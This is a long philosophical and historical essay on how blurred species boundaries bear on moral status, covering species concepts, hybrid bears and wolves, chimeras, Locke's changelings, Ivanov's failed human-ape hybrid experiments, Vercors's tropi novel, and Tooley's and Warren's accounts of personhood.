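# Fuzzy species boundaries and the moral status of hybrids, extinct hominins and non-human persons

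## Species concepts, moral status and the kinds of boundary case

Moral status is the degree to which a being's interests and claims count for its own sake. Most people give every human being a very high moral status and other animals a much lower one. A common justification is that other animals are not human. Taken literally, this justification depends on membership in a biological species, *Homo sapiens*, so it can be no more exact than the concept of a species.

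The term "species" is less exact than everyday use suggests, because biologists define it in many ways that classify some organisms differently. Some beings fall between species, such as the offspring of two different kinds of bear, or an animal carrying cells from another species. Others, so far only imagined, would think and speak as humans do but have no human ancestors. Philosophers have argued about such beings since the seventeenth century, because human descent, a human body and a human mind do not all occur together in them.

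### Four definitions of a species

Biologists call a definition of this kind a *species concept*. The best known, the biological species concept, defines a species as a group of populations whose members breed with one another, or could, and which is reproductively isolated from other such groups. O'Brien and Luo (2023), in *Taxonomic species recognition should be consistent*, describe it as the default choice over some thirty others. To apply it, a biologist asks whether two populations produce fertile young together. Horses and donkeys count as separate species because their offspring, mules, are nearly always sterile.

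The word "nearly" causes problems. Zachos (2018), in *(New) Species concepts, species delimitation and the inherent limitations of taxonomy*, points out that horses and donkeys have on rare occasions produced fertile hybrids, so a rule of absolute isolation would make them one species. But Wu (2023), in *What are species and how are they formed?*, argues that biologists can apply isolation consistently only if it means zero exchange of genes, and that many accepted species then fail the test. Wolves and coyotes would have difficulty passing it. *Studies of wolf x coyote hybridization via artificial insemination* describes hybrids of the two that lived for at least four years in captivity and bred with each other. One also produced live pups when crossed with a grey wolf. Artificial insemination shows that the animals can produce offspring together, but not whether they would mate if they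 met.

Polar bears and brown bears can interbreed but rarely do. Their hybrids are fertile and have bred both in captivity and in the wild, according to Puckett (2025) in *Phylogeography of introgression*. *Recent Hybridization between a Polar Bear and Grizzly Bears* traced eight wild hybrids in the Canadian Arctic to one female polar bear and two male grizzlies (North American brown bears). Researchers later analysed samples from 371 polar bears and 440 grizzlies across Canada, Alaska and Greenland and confirmed only the same eight hybrids, the University of Manitoba's UM Today reported. Polar bears and brown bears are therefore one species if species are defined by whether they can interbreed, but two if they are defined by whether they usually do.

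The biological species concept does not apply to organisms that reproduce asexually, which include many insects, some reptiles and amphibians, and vast numbers of plants, fungi and bacteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* concludes that, under this concept, most organisms would belong to no species.

The evolutionary species concept defines species by descent instead of mating. ISKO's *Species*, an encyclopedia entry from the International Society for Knowledge Organization, gives the version the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson published in 1961. Simpson defined a species as a lineage (a continuous line of ancestral and descendant populations) that evolves separately from other lineages and has its own role and tendencies. This definition applies to bacteria and fossils as easily as to wolves, but it is vague because lineages can be more or less separate.

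Taxonomists have debated for decades whether the red wolf of the United States is a distinct species. *Considering Pleistocene North American wolves and coyotes* sets out two accounts. In the first, all the ancestry of the continent's wolves and coyotes goes back to two species, the grey wolf and the coyote, and the red wolf is a mixture of them. In the second, a third species also contributed. The National Academies' *Current Evidence Supports Classification of Red Wolf as a Distinct Species* (2019) favoured classifying it as a distinct species, but the debate continued. In 2025 Colossal Biosciences, a Texas company, said that it had cloned red wolves. According to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Colossal Biosciences Said It Cloned Red Wolves. Is It for Real?*, this made an already messy debate over preserving the animal messier.

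Puckett reports that the brown bears on three Alaskan islands, Admiralty, Baranof and Chichagof, descend from an isolated population of polar bears. From the height of the last ice age onwards, male brown bears kept arriving and mating with them, and today the islands' bears count as brown bears with some polar bear ancestry. The population was continuous throughout, and nobody could name the generation in which it changed from one species to the other.

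Phylogenetic concepts instead define a species as the smallest branch of the tree of life that a biologist can tell apart from its neighbours. Specialists in cyanobacteria, which are photosynthetic bacteria, mostly work this way. *A hitchhiker's guide to modern, practical cyanobacterial taxonomy* explains that they look for the lowest group made up of an ancestor and its descendants that has a distinguishing new trait in its form, habitat, DNA or chemistry. This approach is convenient for bacteria because it doesn't depend on mating. Its drawback is that it can split one species into several. *Inferring Time‐to‐Speciation From Hybrid Zone Analysis Informs Assessments of Taxonomic Inflation* warns that populations can form a branch of their own very early in their divergence, when they are still plainly one species. Zachos thinks the version based on diagnosable differences ends up recognising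 every distinct population as a species, so that "What is a species?" becomes much the same question as "What is a population?"

The homeostatic property cluster account has no single test for species membership. Robert and Baylis (2003) explain in *Crossing Species Boundaries* that, on this account, a species has a cluster of typical traits, and a member must have some set of them, but no particular trait or set is required. A three-legged dog is still a dog because it has so many of the other traits. The term "homeostatic" refers to the causal process, such as interbreeding or a common pattern of development, that keeps the traits together.

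The account suits ordinary cases well. But there is no agreed list of traits for any species, and a wolf–coyote hybrid will have many of the traits in both clusters, with no rule for how many are enough to make it a member of either species. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry adds that species contain stable differences as well as similarities (a caterpillar looks nothing like the butterfly it becomes) and that the processes that hold a species together vary by region. Common descent is the usual explanation for why dissimilar populations under different pressures belong to one species, and that explanation leads back to lineages.

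### Why biologists keep several concepts

In 2003, Robert and Baylis found between nine and twenty-two definitions of species in the literature. Wilkins (2011), in *Philosophically speaking, how many species concepts are there?*, counted twenty-six and added one, though he thought they reduced to seven basic ideas. Zachos counted at least thirty-four. These totals depend on when two wordings count as one concept, so the rise is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems. Stankowski and Ravinet (2021) measured disagreement more directly by surveying researchers. *Quantifying the use of species concepts* reports that two researchers picked at random will most likely disagree about what species are. Experience made no difference, but researchers with similar training who studied the same organism disagreed less.

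Pluralists argue that species concepts conflict because interbreeding, common ancestry and adaptation to a niche are all real processes that divide the tree of life in somewhat different ways, not because biologists are ignorant of the facts. Monists hold that there is one correct concept. Their most popular candidate is a broad form of the lineage idea, which treats reproductive isolation, distinctive traits and other criteria as evidence that a lineage is evolving on its own. *Consensus and a Unified Species Paradigm* (Conix, 2022) describes this approach and the standing objection that such an abstract definition only moves the dispute to the choice of evidence. For example, a biologist who goes by interbreeding and one who goes by visible differences can agree that species are lineages and still count different numbers of them.

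Zachos accepts the lineage view and concedes most of the objection. Evolution is continuous, but taxonomists must answer yes or no, so there will always be a grey area where lumping two populations together is as right as splitting them. A ruling on species status there resembles an executive decision. Such decisions have practical effects. *Evaluating the use of taxonomy in the IUCN Red List* examined the expert groups behind the international list of threatened species. It found that the authority for birds uses the reproductive concept, while two of the mammal groups had deliberately adopted the diagnosable one. Another group described confusion caused by the diagnosable concept.

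Nobody designed these species concepts to settle who has rights. Butlin and Stankowski (2020), in *Is it time to abandon the biological species concept?*, defend the reproductive definition on the ground that a concept is justified if it helps people make sense of the natural world. That standard is sensible for a biologist, but a moral theory that relies on the word "human" needs a further reason to prefer one concept to another, and biology does not supply it.

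### What makes an organism human

Robert and Baylis observe that under the reproductive concept, two human communities that never intermarried because of religious hostility might count as different species. This objection works only against versions of the concept based on actual mating. The usual wording includes populations that *could* interbreed, so all living humans count as one species. It is harder to find something that all living humans have and no other organism has.

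The search for a trait shared by all members of a species and no others will probably fail. A trait found in every member so far can be missing from the next one through mutation, recombination or chance, and a single exception shows that it was not essential. Other species may also have the trait, because related species inherit much the same genes from common ancestors and distant ones can evolve similar traits independently, as primates and pandas did with opposable thumbs. Robert and Baylis point out that some people are born without the capacity to acquire language, an obvious candidate for the defining human trait, and no one concludes that they belong to another species.

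Genes do not clearly define the human species either. Writing two years after the first drafts of the human genome, Robert and Baylis noted that any two people's DNA is about 99.9 per cent identical, but that there is no fixed 99.9 per cent that everyone shares. They put the difference between humans and chimpanzees at 1.2 to 1.6 per cent. Geneticists have since sequenced many more genomes, but the argument does not depend on the exact figures. Even if someone found a sequence that every living human carries and no other organism does, a child born with a mutation in that sequence would still be human.

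The child is human because of its parents. On the view that the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry presents as the one that fits evolutionary biology, being part of the lineage *Homo sapiens* is necessary and sufficient for being human, while rationality, sociability and moral agency are neither. The philosopher Michael Devitt objects that being related to other humans doesn't explain what makes those other humans human. He argues that a set of intrinsic properties does, namely the ones that cause a species' typical traits. His critics reply that such properties don't follow species boundaries. For example, the developmental mechanism that gives zebras their stripes is missing in some zebras and present in cats. A biologist already has to know who descends from whom to know which mechanisms belong to which species.

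The reply seems right as taxonomy, but it is awkward for ethics, because "human" then describes a being's ancestry and leaves open what that being can feel, understand or do.

### Moral status, persons and two different questions

*Full moral status* is the highest level of moral status that people usually recognise, and nearly everyone thinks adult humans have it. It brings strong protection against being killed or used as a mere tool for someone else's purposes. On most views, a mouse has some moral status but not full moral status, so its pain matters, but a good enough reason may justify killing it. A stone has no moral status, so smashing it can wrong its owner but not the stone itself.

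*Human* here means a member of the species *Homo sapiens* and nothing more. *Person* is a separate term, and in this debate a technical one, for a being with capacities such as self-awareness, reasoning and planning, whatever its species. A newborn baby is human but not yet a person in this sense, while an intelligent alien would be a person without being human. (Lawyers also speak of "legal persons", which can hold rights and duties in law and include companies. That is another matter.)

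Classifying something as human depends on the facts and on a species concept, but whether being human matters is a moral question that no genetic test could answer. People often draw moral conclusions from classification, most commonly by arguing that species cannot matter morally because their boundaries are blurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human/Non-Human Chimeras* (2009) rejects this inference. Philosophers also disagree about where to draw the line between life and death, or between killing and letting die, but they do not conclude that those distinctions are irrelevant. A boundary can also shift and still matter morally. Families and nations gain and lose members all the time, yet people still owe something special to their relatives and fellow citizens.

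The opposite inference also fails, because a sharp boundary may have no moral importance, as with blood groups. Blurred species boundaries do threaten a more specific belief, that moral protection rises from slight to nearly absolute exactly where the human species begins. If there is no exact place, anyone who holds this belief must either accept that moral status also changes gradually, or choose where to draw the line and find another reason to defend it.

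### Kinds of boundary case

A *boundary case* is a being that different species concepts classify differently, or one that has the capacities of a person without being human. The term covers quite different things, and people especially often confuse hybrids with chimeras.

A *hybrid* has parents from two species and carries both their genomes in every cell. Mules and the eight Arctic bears are hybrids. A *chimera* is a single organism built of cells from two or more embryos, and each cell keeps the genome it started with. Laboratories have made a chimera called the geep by fusing a sheep embryo with a goat embryo; it grows wool on some parts of its body and hair on others. In the loosest sense most people are chimeras, because cells pass between a mother and her fetus and remain. The ethical debate is about human cells in other animals. Because a chimera is a patchwork, the worries depend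 largely on where those cells end up, and human cells in a pig's brain raise different worries from human cells in its kidney.

Gene-edited animals have ordinary ancestry and altered DNA. *A pair of genetically engineered pups joins a growing pack* (Stein, 1 December 2026) reports that the Texas company Colossal says it has created two more dire wolves, a species that died out thousands of years ago, to join three earlier ones. The earlier three grew from grey wolf cells that Colossal had edited so that the animals would resemble dire wolves. If lineage determines species, they are unusual grey wolves, because they do not descend from dire wolves. Calling them dire wolves makes sense only if having the right traits is enough. The label makes no moral difference for a wolf, but the same disagreement would arise over an ape edited to have human traits.

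Extinct relatives blur the species boundary over time. Every human descends through an unbroken series of parents from ancestors that were not *Homo sapiens*, and the gap between humans and chimpanzees looks clean only because all the intermediate forms are extinct. Neanderthals are the best-known example among the *hominins*, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. Biologists have classed them both as a separate species and as a kind of *Homo sapiens*.

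A person of wholly separate origin, such as an intelligent alien, is the easiest case to classify. It has no human ancestors, so on the lineage view it is not human, even if all its genes matched a human's. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on species draws a comparison with families: a son's best friend may look exactly like him without being related to him. The only difficult question is whether not being human should affect how people treat the alien.

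### Three claims about species

The strongest claim is that species membership matters in itself, so that a human would count for more than a non-human with the same thoughts, feelings and plans. Critics call this *speciesism*, which means giving a being's interests more or less weight because of its species. A similar view may underlie the unease about mixing species. Robert and Baylis detect a strong wish to avoid anything that would cast doubt on the idea that only humans can have full moral status. Defenders of the claim can appeal to kinship, as people do when they put their own children before equally deserving strangers. But kinship only explains what relatives owe one another. Most people think that an alien, though unrelated to us, would also do wrong by killing a human for convenience, so kinship cannot be the whole basis of human moral status. Hybrids are a particular problem for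 the claim, since their moral status might depend on which species concept someone happens to prefer.

A more modest claim is that species is evidence of what matters morally, perhaps personhood or the ability to suffer. Being human is good evidence of either, so nobody has to test a stranger for self-awareness before respecting that stranger's rights. A doubtful classification is then much less of a problem, because it removes one piece of evidence and leaves the others. If we can't classify a chimera, the sensible response is to find out what it can feel and do.

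The remaining position, *moral individualism*, holds that a being's moral status depends on its own features and that species does not matter at all. When a being's capacities are clear, moral individualists agree about its status with those who treat species as a sign of capacities. They disagree when the capacities are in doubt, because moral individualists would not let the label "human" decide the case. Both views have a problem with newborn babies and people with the most severe cognitive disabilities. If full moral status requires the capacities of a person, these humans do not qualify, and anyone who ties status to personhood must either find another basis for protecting them fully or accept that they have a weaker claim.

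## Monstrous births, apes and missing links, 1690 to the 1960s

In seventeenth-century Europe, priests and lawyers had to decide whether severely malformed babies, then called "monsters", were human. Whether anyone baptised or killed such a baby could depend on their decision. The English philosopher John Locke used these cases in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1690) to argue that the human species has no exact natural boundary.

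### Locke on monsters and changelings

Many scholars in Locke's time believed that each species has a *real essence*, an inner constitution that all its members share and that makes them what they are. Locke accepted that every object has some inner constitution that produces its visible qualities. But nobody knew what these constitutions were, so people could not be using them to sort things into species. They sort by *nominal essence*, his term for the set of qualities they have attached to a name. In his example, an Englishman raised in Jamaica, who had never seen or heard of ice, might find his washing water frozen one winter in England and call it hardened water. He would not consider it a new species, just as he would not consider cold jelly a different species from warm jelly.

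Learned people in Locke's day usually defined man as a rational animal. A rival definition was a featherless two-legged animal with broad nails. Locke noticed that people who defined man by reason still judged by shape in practice. He wrote that they had more than once debated whether to keep a baby alive, or whether to baptise it, only because it looked wrong, when nobody could yet know whether it would grow up able to reason.

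Locke took one case from the French scholar Gilles Ménage. The future abbot of Saint-Martin, born at Caen, looked so little like a human baby that the people around him hesitated to baptise him. They eventually did, and provisionally declared him a man until time showed what he was. He was known all his life as Abbot Malotru, meaning "ill-shaped". Locke thought the child would have been killed if he had looked slightly odder, though he saw no reason why a rational soul could not go with a longer face or a flatter nose. The provisional ruling was sensible because it kept the child alive while the evidence was missing.

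"Changeling" then meant a person with a severe intellectual disability. Locke described changelings who had lived for forty years without any appearance of reason, and suggested that they were "something between a man and a beast", which he expected to shock readers. One reply was that a changeling has rational parents and must therefore have a rational soul. Locke answered that nobody really believed this, because people everywhere destroyed malformed babies who also had rational parents.

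Locke then asked his readers to imagine changing a changeling's body. People accept a well-shaped changeling as a man with a rational soul, even though the soul never shows. They begin to hesitate if its ears are a little longer and more pointed and its nose a little flatter, and they hesitate more if its face is also narrower and longer. Once the head is wholly that of another animal, they are certain that the creature has no rational soul and must be killed. Locke asked exactly which shape marks the limit. Because the changeling's mind stays the same throughout, his example also shows that people who claimed to care about reason were in fact responding to bodily shape.

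A modern biologist would say that both the changeling and the malformed baby are human because their parents are. Locke considered sorting animals by descent and rejected it, partly because species cross. His examples were mules, "jumarts" (the supposed offspring of a bull and a mare), reports that women had conceived by drills, which are large African monkeys, and a creature he said he had once seen whose parents were a cat and a rat. Only the mule is real, but it is enough to show that a pedigree can leave an animal's species undecided. He also objected that he would have to go to the Indies and inspect an animal's parents to learn whether it was a tiger. Someone who defines species by descent can accept this, because it only shows that an animal's species can be hard to find out.

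Locke thought that people base their ideas of species on combinations of qualities that occur together in nature, rather than inventing them at will. Nobody joins the voice of a sheep to the shape of a horse except in fantasy. But people choose how many of those qualities to include in the meaning of a name, and their choices differ.

Book II of the *Essay* has a story about a parrot, which Locke took from the memoirs of the diplomat Sir William Temple. An old parrot in Brazil was said to have answered questions from the Dutch governor, Prince Maurice, like a reasonable creature, and to have told him that it looked after the chickens. Locke's argument doesn't depend on the story being true. Anyone who heard a parrot reason and philosophise, he wrote, would call it a very intelligent parrot, not a man. They would still say that a human being who never reasoned was a man, though a dull one.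 Locke made the same point in Book III about Balaam's ass, the talking donkey in the Bible. Even if it had talked sensibly all its life, he thought, people would not have counted it as one of their own species.

Locke used a separate word, *person*, for a thinking being that can recognise itself as the same self at different times. A parrot that could do this would be a person without being a man. Philosophers took up the idea of non-human persons again in the 1970s.

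Locke also held that moral terms differ from the names of animals because people fix their meaning by definition, much as mathematicians define a triangle. If murder deserves death, then every act that fits the definition of murder deserves it, whatever naturalists discover. Later in Book III he applied this to the word "man". When moralists say that man is subject to law, he wrote, they mean a rational being with a body. Naturalists could dispute whether a changeling was physically a man without affecting the moral rule. On this definition, a monkey that could understand general signs and reason from them would be subject to law, however little it looked like a human.

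This answers the question of who has duties, but not who is protected. A newborn baby has no duties, and killing it is still wrong. Locke raised this harder question himself when he discussed a reported monster with a man's head and a hog's body. He asked whether it would have been murder to destroy a creature that was human down to the middle and swine below, but he did not answer. He left the fate of changelings after death to God, who does not distinguish his creatures by names that people have made up, and added that nothing people decided about it would make their state better or worse. That may be true of the afterlife, but the story of the abbot shows that a baby's life on earth could depend on what people called it.

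### Apes, rational beings and ancestors

In the eighteenth century the Scottish judge Lord Monboddo argued that orang-utans, a name Europeans then also used for chimpanzees, were human. Clark (1993), in *Apes and the Idea of Kindred*, quotes his evidence, which came from travellers' tales. The apes were said to walk upright, use sticks as weapons, live in society, build huts of branches, and carry off African girls as slaves. Monboddo admitted that they had no language, but thought they had made some progress in the arts of life and had not yet developed it.

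The idea met with ridicule. In his novel *Melincourt*, the satirist Thomas Love Peacock had an ape, Sir Oran Haut-ton, stand for Parliament in a borough called Onevote. The German philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder replied more seriously, telling his readers that the apes were not their brothers but that the American Indian and the African were. Herder had good reason to insist on the second point because, as Clark points out, some of the same generation who wondered whether apes belonged to the human species also wondered whether to exclude certain peoples from it. Voltaire excluded the "Hottentots", a colonial name for the Khoekhoe of southern Africa.

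Clark considers Monboddo gravely misinformed about apes but right that a human being need not be able to speak. That is a good reply to anyone who would exclude apes because they lack speech, but it doesn't show that apes are human, since plenty of animals lack speech and, on the lineage view, being human depends on ancestry. Sorting by resemblance was also dangerous in practice, because whoever did the sorting could choose which resemblances to count.

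Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy made the classification of orang-utans much less important. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) he based duty on reason. He argued that the moral law holds for all rational beings, not only humans, and that every rational being is an end in itself and may not be used merely as a means. Thirty years earlier he had written at length about the likely inhabitants of other planets, and in his view the same law would have applied to them as rational beings.

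Kant would have needed to know whether an orang-utan could act on principles to decide what he owed it, and he could not have learned this from its anatomy. He thought animals could not act on principles, and that cruelty to them was wrong mainly because it hardens people towards one another. But Locke's changelings are as much of a problem for Kant as for the people Locke criticised, because Kant wrote as though every human being had dignity, while his argument directly supports this only for those who can reason.

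Locke's doubtful cases were rare accidents of birth, but Charles Darwin found doubtful cases among the ancestors of everyone alive. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he wrote that in the series of forms leading from some ape-like creature to present-day humans, "it would be impossible to fix on any definite point" at which to start using the term "man". He added that this mattered very little, which was probably right for his purpose of classifying human races. It matters much more to someone who believes that full moral status begins with the human species, because somewhere in the series there would have to be a child who had it and parents who did not.

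### Ivanov's attempts to breed a hybrid

The Russian biologist Ilya Ivanov tried to produce an intermediate between living species. He was the leading expert on artificial insemination. Elhuyar, a Basque science publisher, reports that his methods let one stallion father foals with 500 mares, compared with twenty or thirty by natural mating. He had also crossed zebras with donkeys and bison with cows. At a zoologists' congress in Graz in 1910, he said that artificial insemination might produce a human-ape hybrid.

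Other scientists shared Ivanov's idea. Scientific American's *Scientific Ethics and Stalin's Ape-Man Superwarriors* reports that the German scientist Hans Friedenthal compared the blood of humans and apes in 1900, found the two more alike than expected, and suggested that human and ape reproductive cells might be compatible too. Two other researchers planned to inseminate chimpanzees, and one of them lost his teaching post over it. In 1924 the Pasteur Institute in Paris offered Ivanov the use of its chimpanzee station at Kindia in French Guinea, and a Soviet finance commission later gave him $10,000.

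Ivanov reached Kindia in March 1926 but could do nothing because all the chimpanzees were immature. Hunters had taken them from the wild as infants. According to documents Ivanov managed to see, the station had bought about seven hundred since 1923, and more than half had died before shipment to Paris.

That summer in France, Ivanov joined an experiment by the surgeon Serge Voronoff, who was famous for transplanting glands. Voronoff had put human ovaries into a chimpanzee called Nora, and Ivanov inseminated her with human sperm. According to Elhuyar, *Time* magazine reported that the baby would be biologically human. If the transplant had worked, this would have been correct by descent, since the egg and sperm would both have come from humans and Nora would only have carried the child. But Nora was not pregnant.

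Ivanov went back to Guinea in November 1926 to catch adult chimpanzees. He inseminated two females with human sperm on 28 February 1927 and a third on 25 June. He also planned to inseminate African women with chimpanzee sperm at a local hospital, without their knowledge and under the pretence of a medical examination, but the French colonial authorities forbade it. In July he sailed for France with thirteen chimpanzees. Two of the inseminated females died on the way and the third died in France. Examination showed that none had conceived.

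Accounts differ on how many chimpanzees Ivanov left with. Popular Science reports twenty, of which four survived the journey. Elhuyar and Roads & Kingdoms, a travel magazine, both report thirteen, and Roads & Kingdoms adds that ten of them went on to a new primate centre at Sukhumi on the Black Sea. All the accounts that give the number of inseminated females put it at three. So few attempts provide almost no evidence on whether a hybrid is possible, because inseminations often fail even within one species. James Mallet, an evolutionary biologist at Harvard, told Popular Science that a human–chimpanzee hybrid is theoretically possible but highly unlikely after some six million years of separate evolution.

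At Sukhumi, Ivanov planned to inseminate women volunteers. He obtained permission in the spring of 1929 and found at least one willing woman, but the centre's only adult ape, a 26-year-old orang-utan named Tarzan, died of a brain haemorrhage before the experiment could begin. Elhuyar and Popular Science both say that the experiment never took place, so Roads & Kingdoms is probably wrong to say that Ivanov inseminated women there.

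The Soviet Academy of Sciences withdrew its support when it heard about the plan for the hospital in Guinea. Its reason, quoted in Scientific American, was that such conduct could undermine Africans' trust in European researchers and hinder later expeditions. The secret police arrested Ivanov in December 1930 on an unrelated political charge, and he died in exile in Kazakhstan in 1932.

Historians still disagree about why the Soviet government funded this work. Etkind (2008), in *Beyond eugenics*, discusses three possible motives: propaganda for atheism, a supply of apes for the rejuvenation treatments then popular with the Bolshevik elite, and the creation of a new socialist man. No evidence supports the popular story that Stalin wanted an army of ape-men. People who repeat it cite Rossiianov's (2003) historical study, *Beyond Species*, but Scientific American points out that the supposed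 order from Stalin does not appear there.

A healthy hybrid would have been striking evidence that humans and apes are related, but it would not have settled how people should treat the hybrid. Ivanov's conduct shows that being classed as human does not guarantee good treatment either. The women at the hospital were human by every definition of the species, and he was ready to use them in the same way as the chimpanzees.

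### A murder trial to define the human

Nobody is known to have produced a human–ape hybrid, but writers since the 1990s have often argued about what one would mean. The French novelist Vercors had already put one at the centre of a murder trial in his 1952 novel *Les Animaux dénaturés*. Vercors was the pen name of Jean Bruller, a member of the wartime Resistance. According to BookWyrm, a site for readers, the novel has appeared in English under three titles, including *You Shall Know Them* and *The Murder of the Missing Link*, and became the film *Skullduggery* in 1970.

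EBSCO's *You Shall Know Them by Vercors* describes a novel in which an expedition to New Guinea finds a large tribe of living creatures midway between apes and humans, and calls them "tropis". The tropis have fur, heavy brows and hands in place of feet, but they walk upright, make tools, use fire, bury their dead and communicate through language. A priest on the expedition does not know whether to baptise them, and dreads both leaving humans unbaptised and giving the sacrament to animals. An Australian company wants to use them as unpaid labour in wool production, which would be legal if they are animals and slavery if they are human.

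No law defines a human being, so a journalist named Douglas Templemore sets out to make a court define one. He has a female tropi artificially inseminated with his own sperm, kills the son she bears, and arranges his own arrest. He may be hanged if the court convicts him of murder, which it can do only if the child was human.

The court decides that a "spirit of religion" makes a being human. The captive tropis seem to lack it, because they have no taboos or amulets. Then the court learns that the wild tropis of the hills smoke their meat as a ritual and not to preserve it, and on this evidence it declares the tropis human. Templemore still goes free, because the court will not apply the ruling retroactively to the killing.

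The outcome is humane, but the test is poor. It cannot work for individuals, because babies and many adults have no religion. The court avoids this problem by judging the tropis as a group, so the captives count as human because of their relatives in the hills. But the court must then know which beings belong together before it can apply the test, and it cannot learn that from a ritual. If it groups the captives with the hill tropis because of common descent, it is classifying them by descent rather than religion.

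The test also has little to do with the issue at trial. The company's plan would be wrong because forced labour harms those made to do it, and creatures that talk, make tools and bury their dead can plainly suffer from it whether or not they hold anything sacred. If the hill tropis had smoked their meat to stop it rotting, the court would have reached the opposite verdict about beings with the same minds. A defender of the test could say that religion is only a sign of something deeper, such as the ability to step back from nature and ask what it means. That ability is a better criterion, but other signs of it should then count too, and burying the dead seems at least as good a sign as smoking meat.

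Moser (2025), in *A Derridean Interpretation of Vercors's Early Attempt to Problematize the Concept*, concludes that Vercors may have fallen into a "speciesist trap", but still finds the novel a useful starting point for rethinking the line between humans and other animals. The criticism certainly applies to one assumption shared by everyone in the story, that whether the company may enslave the tropis depends on whether they are human or animal. They could have asked instead whether anyone may enslave a talking animal.

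Templemore's acquittal makes much more sense as law than as ethics. A court should not punish someone under a definition that did not exist when he acted, but if the child had full moral status, he had it from birth, before any court ruled on it. Templemore also fathered and killed his son to settle a point of law, a clear case of what Kant meant by using someone merely as a means. Although the son is the one who dies, the story treats the killing as a sacrifice by the father, who risks the gallows.

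Vercors wrote after the Nazi genocide, when others were also trying to say what all humans have in common. In 1950 UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural organisation, declared that all men belong to the same species. Clark argues that UNESCO meant this as a moral claim and could not have based it on a shared mental capacity such as reason. The Nazis had also murdered people they called mentally unfit. Objecting only that the victims were in fact rational would imply that the murders were wrong only because the Nazis had misjudged their victims.

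The same objection applies to a spirit of religion, or to any other capacity that some humans lack. Clark instead appeals to kinship, arguing that humans owe one another special care because they share ancestors and may share descendants. If kinship is the right basis, Templemore did not need a trial, because a tropi had already borne a human's child, which is better evidence of kinship than any ritual.

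## Intelligent aliens and the split between humans and persons, from 1972

Kinship with humans might protect a tropi, but not an intelligent being that has no human relatives. Two American philosophers, Michael Tooley and Mary Anne Warren, wrote about such beings in the early 1970s while arguing about abortion. Opponents of abortion often reasoned that a fetus has a right to life because it is a human being and every human being has that right. Tooley and Warren both thought this argument conflated two ideas. A fetus is biologically human, but in their view belonging to a species does not give anyone a right to life.

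### Tooley's kitten

In *Abortion and Infanticide*, Tooley (1972) used "person" to mean any being with a serious right to life, though the word more often refers to a being's capacities. He argued that to be a person, a being must have the concept of a self that has experiences and continues through time, and must believe that it is such a self.

Tooley based this on an analysis of rights. Roughly, you have a right to something if other people have a duty not to take it from you when you want it. A being can therefore have a right only to things it is able to want. A being with no idea of a lasting self cannot want that self to go on existing, so it has no right to life, though it may have other rights. A newborn kitten can want a pain to stop without any idea of itself. He thought this explained why torturing a newborn kitten outrages people far more than killing one.

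Someone asleep wants nothing at that moment, and someone in a passing depression may want to die. Tooley amended his analysis to give both a right to life, because they have the concept of a self and would want to live if they were awake or well. Inheritance is a harder case, because a small child can own an estate without understanding ownership. Tooley replied that the child will acquire a right to the estate later, and that nobody else has a right to it in the meantime. This seems strained, since a trustee who spent the money would be robbing the child. If children can have rights to things they don't yet understand, Tooley's argument that a right to life depends on being able to want to live is much weaker.

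Tooley's opponents could also say that a fetus will eventually develop the concept of a self, and that this potential already gives it a right to life. He replied by imagining a chemical that makes a kitten grow into a cat with a brain like a human's, able to think and use language. He argued that it would be indefensible to give humans a serious right to life and deny it to such cats. But nobody would have to inject every kitten, and killing an ordinary newborn kitten would be no worse than it is now.

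Tooley then imagined that someone injects a kitten by accident. He thought it would not be seriously wrong to stop the process before the kitten's mind had changed, either with a neutralising chemical or by killing the kitten. He relied on what he called the moral symmetry principle. Under this principle, deliberately stopping a process before it produces its result is morally the same as deliberately not starting it, provided that the motive is the same, stopping it takes hardly any effort, and nothing else about the process matters. The injected kitten has the same kind of potential as a human fetus. If killing the kitten is not seriously wrong, potential alone cannot make it seriously wrong to kill the fetus.

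Tooley supported the principle with an example in which Jones wants Smith dead. Jones might shoot Smith, or he might gladly say nothing about a bomb he knows will kill Smith. Tooley saw no real moral difference between the two. The example is convincing, but it doesn't settle the kitten's case, because the principle covers only processes in which the final result is all that matters. People who value potential will say that the injection has already given the kitten something important, so killing it now is worse than never having injected it.

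The first step of the argument does not depend on the symmetry principle. If a cat could think and talk like an adult human, its species would be a poor reason for killing it.

### Warren's space traveller

Warren (1973), in *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion*, distinguished two senses of "human". In the genetic sense it means a member of our species, and in the moral sense it means any being with full and equal moral rights. The claim that killing innocent humans is wrong is self-evident only in the moral sense, while the claim that a fetus is human is uncontroversial only in the genetic sense. Anyone who switches between the two senses has not shown that abortion is wrong.

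To find out what the moral sense requires, Warren imagined a space traveller who lands on an unknown planet and meets beings unlike any he knows of. He wants to behave morally, so he must decide whether they are people with full moral rights or something he may eat without guilt. He might look for religion, art, tools or shelters. Warren thought these were good evidence but not decisive, because a people might have outgrown them or never developed them. The court in Vercors's novel, by contrast, treated a religious ritual as decisive.

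She suggested that five traits are central to being a person:

- consciousness, and in particular the capacity to feel pain
- reasoning, meaning a developed capacity to solve new and relatively complex problems
- self-motivated activity, which is relatively independent of genetic or direct outside control
- the capacity to communicate, by any means, on indefinitely many topics
- self-awareness and a concept of oneself, as an individual, as a member of a race, or both

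Warren thought a being could be a person without all five traits, and that consciousness and reasoning might well be enough. She claimed that her conclusion about abortion needed only the assumption that a being with none of the five is certainly not a person. But she also accepted that a fetus at seven or eight months can apparently feel pain and may have a rudimentary form of consciousness, so it may have at least one of the traits. Her argument about late fetuses therefore depends on how closely they resemble persons. She judged them less like persons than the average adult mammal, or even the average fish, and concluded that any right to life they have must be weak.

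The traveller also has to judge from the outside whether the beings feel anything. Tooley, writing about Martians, thought their strange bodies would be no reason to deny them a right to life, but that people might doubt whether they had experiences at all if their nervous systems were radically unlike ours.

Warren concluded that being genetically human is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a person. She expected people in the next century to respect the rights of self-aware robots and intelligent aliens, if either ever appeared.

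### What an intelligent alien proves

The case against requiring human status is short:

1. An alien with a mental life like an adult human's would have full moral status.
2. The alien would not be human.
3. Therefore a being can have full moral status without being human.

The second premise holds if species are lineages, because the alien has no human ancestors. The first is a moral judgement. In *Against “Humanism”*, Cushing (2003) reports that the overwhelming majority of his students agreed that killing the film alien E.T. would be as wrong as killing a normal adult human. He found that many people who ate meat and thought that only humans had rights agreed too. One philosopher's students are not a representative sample, but anyone who disagrees with them has to explain why E.T.'s ancestry would make killing him less wrong.

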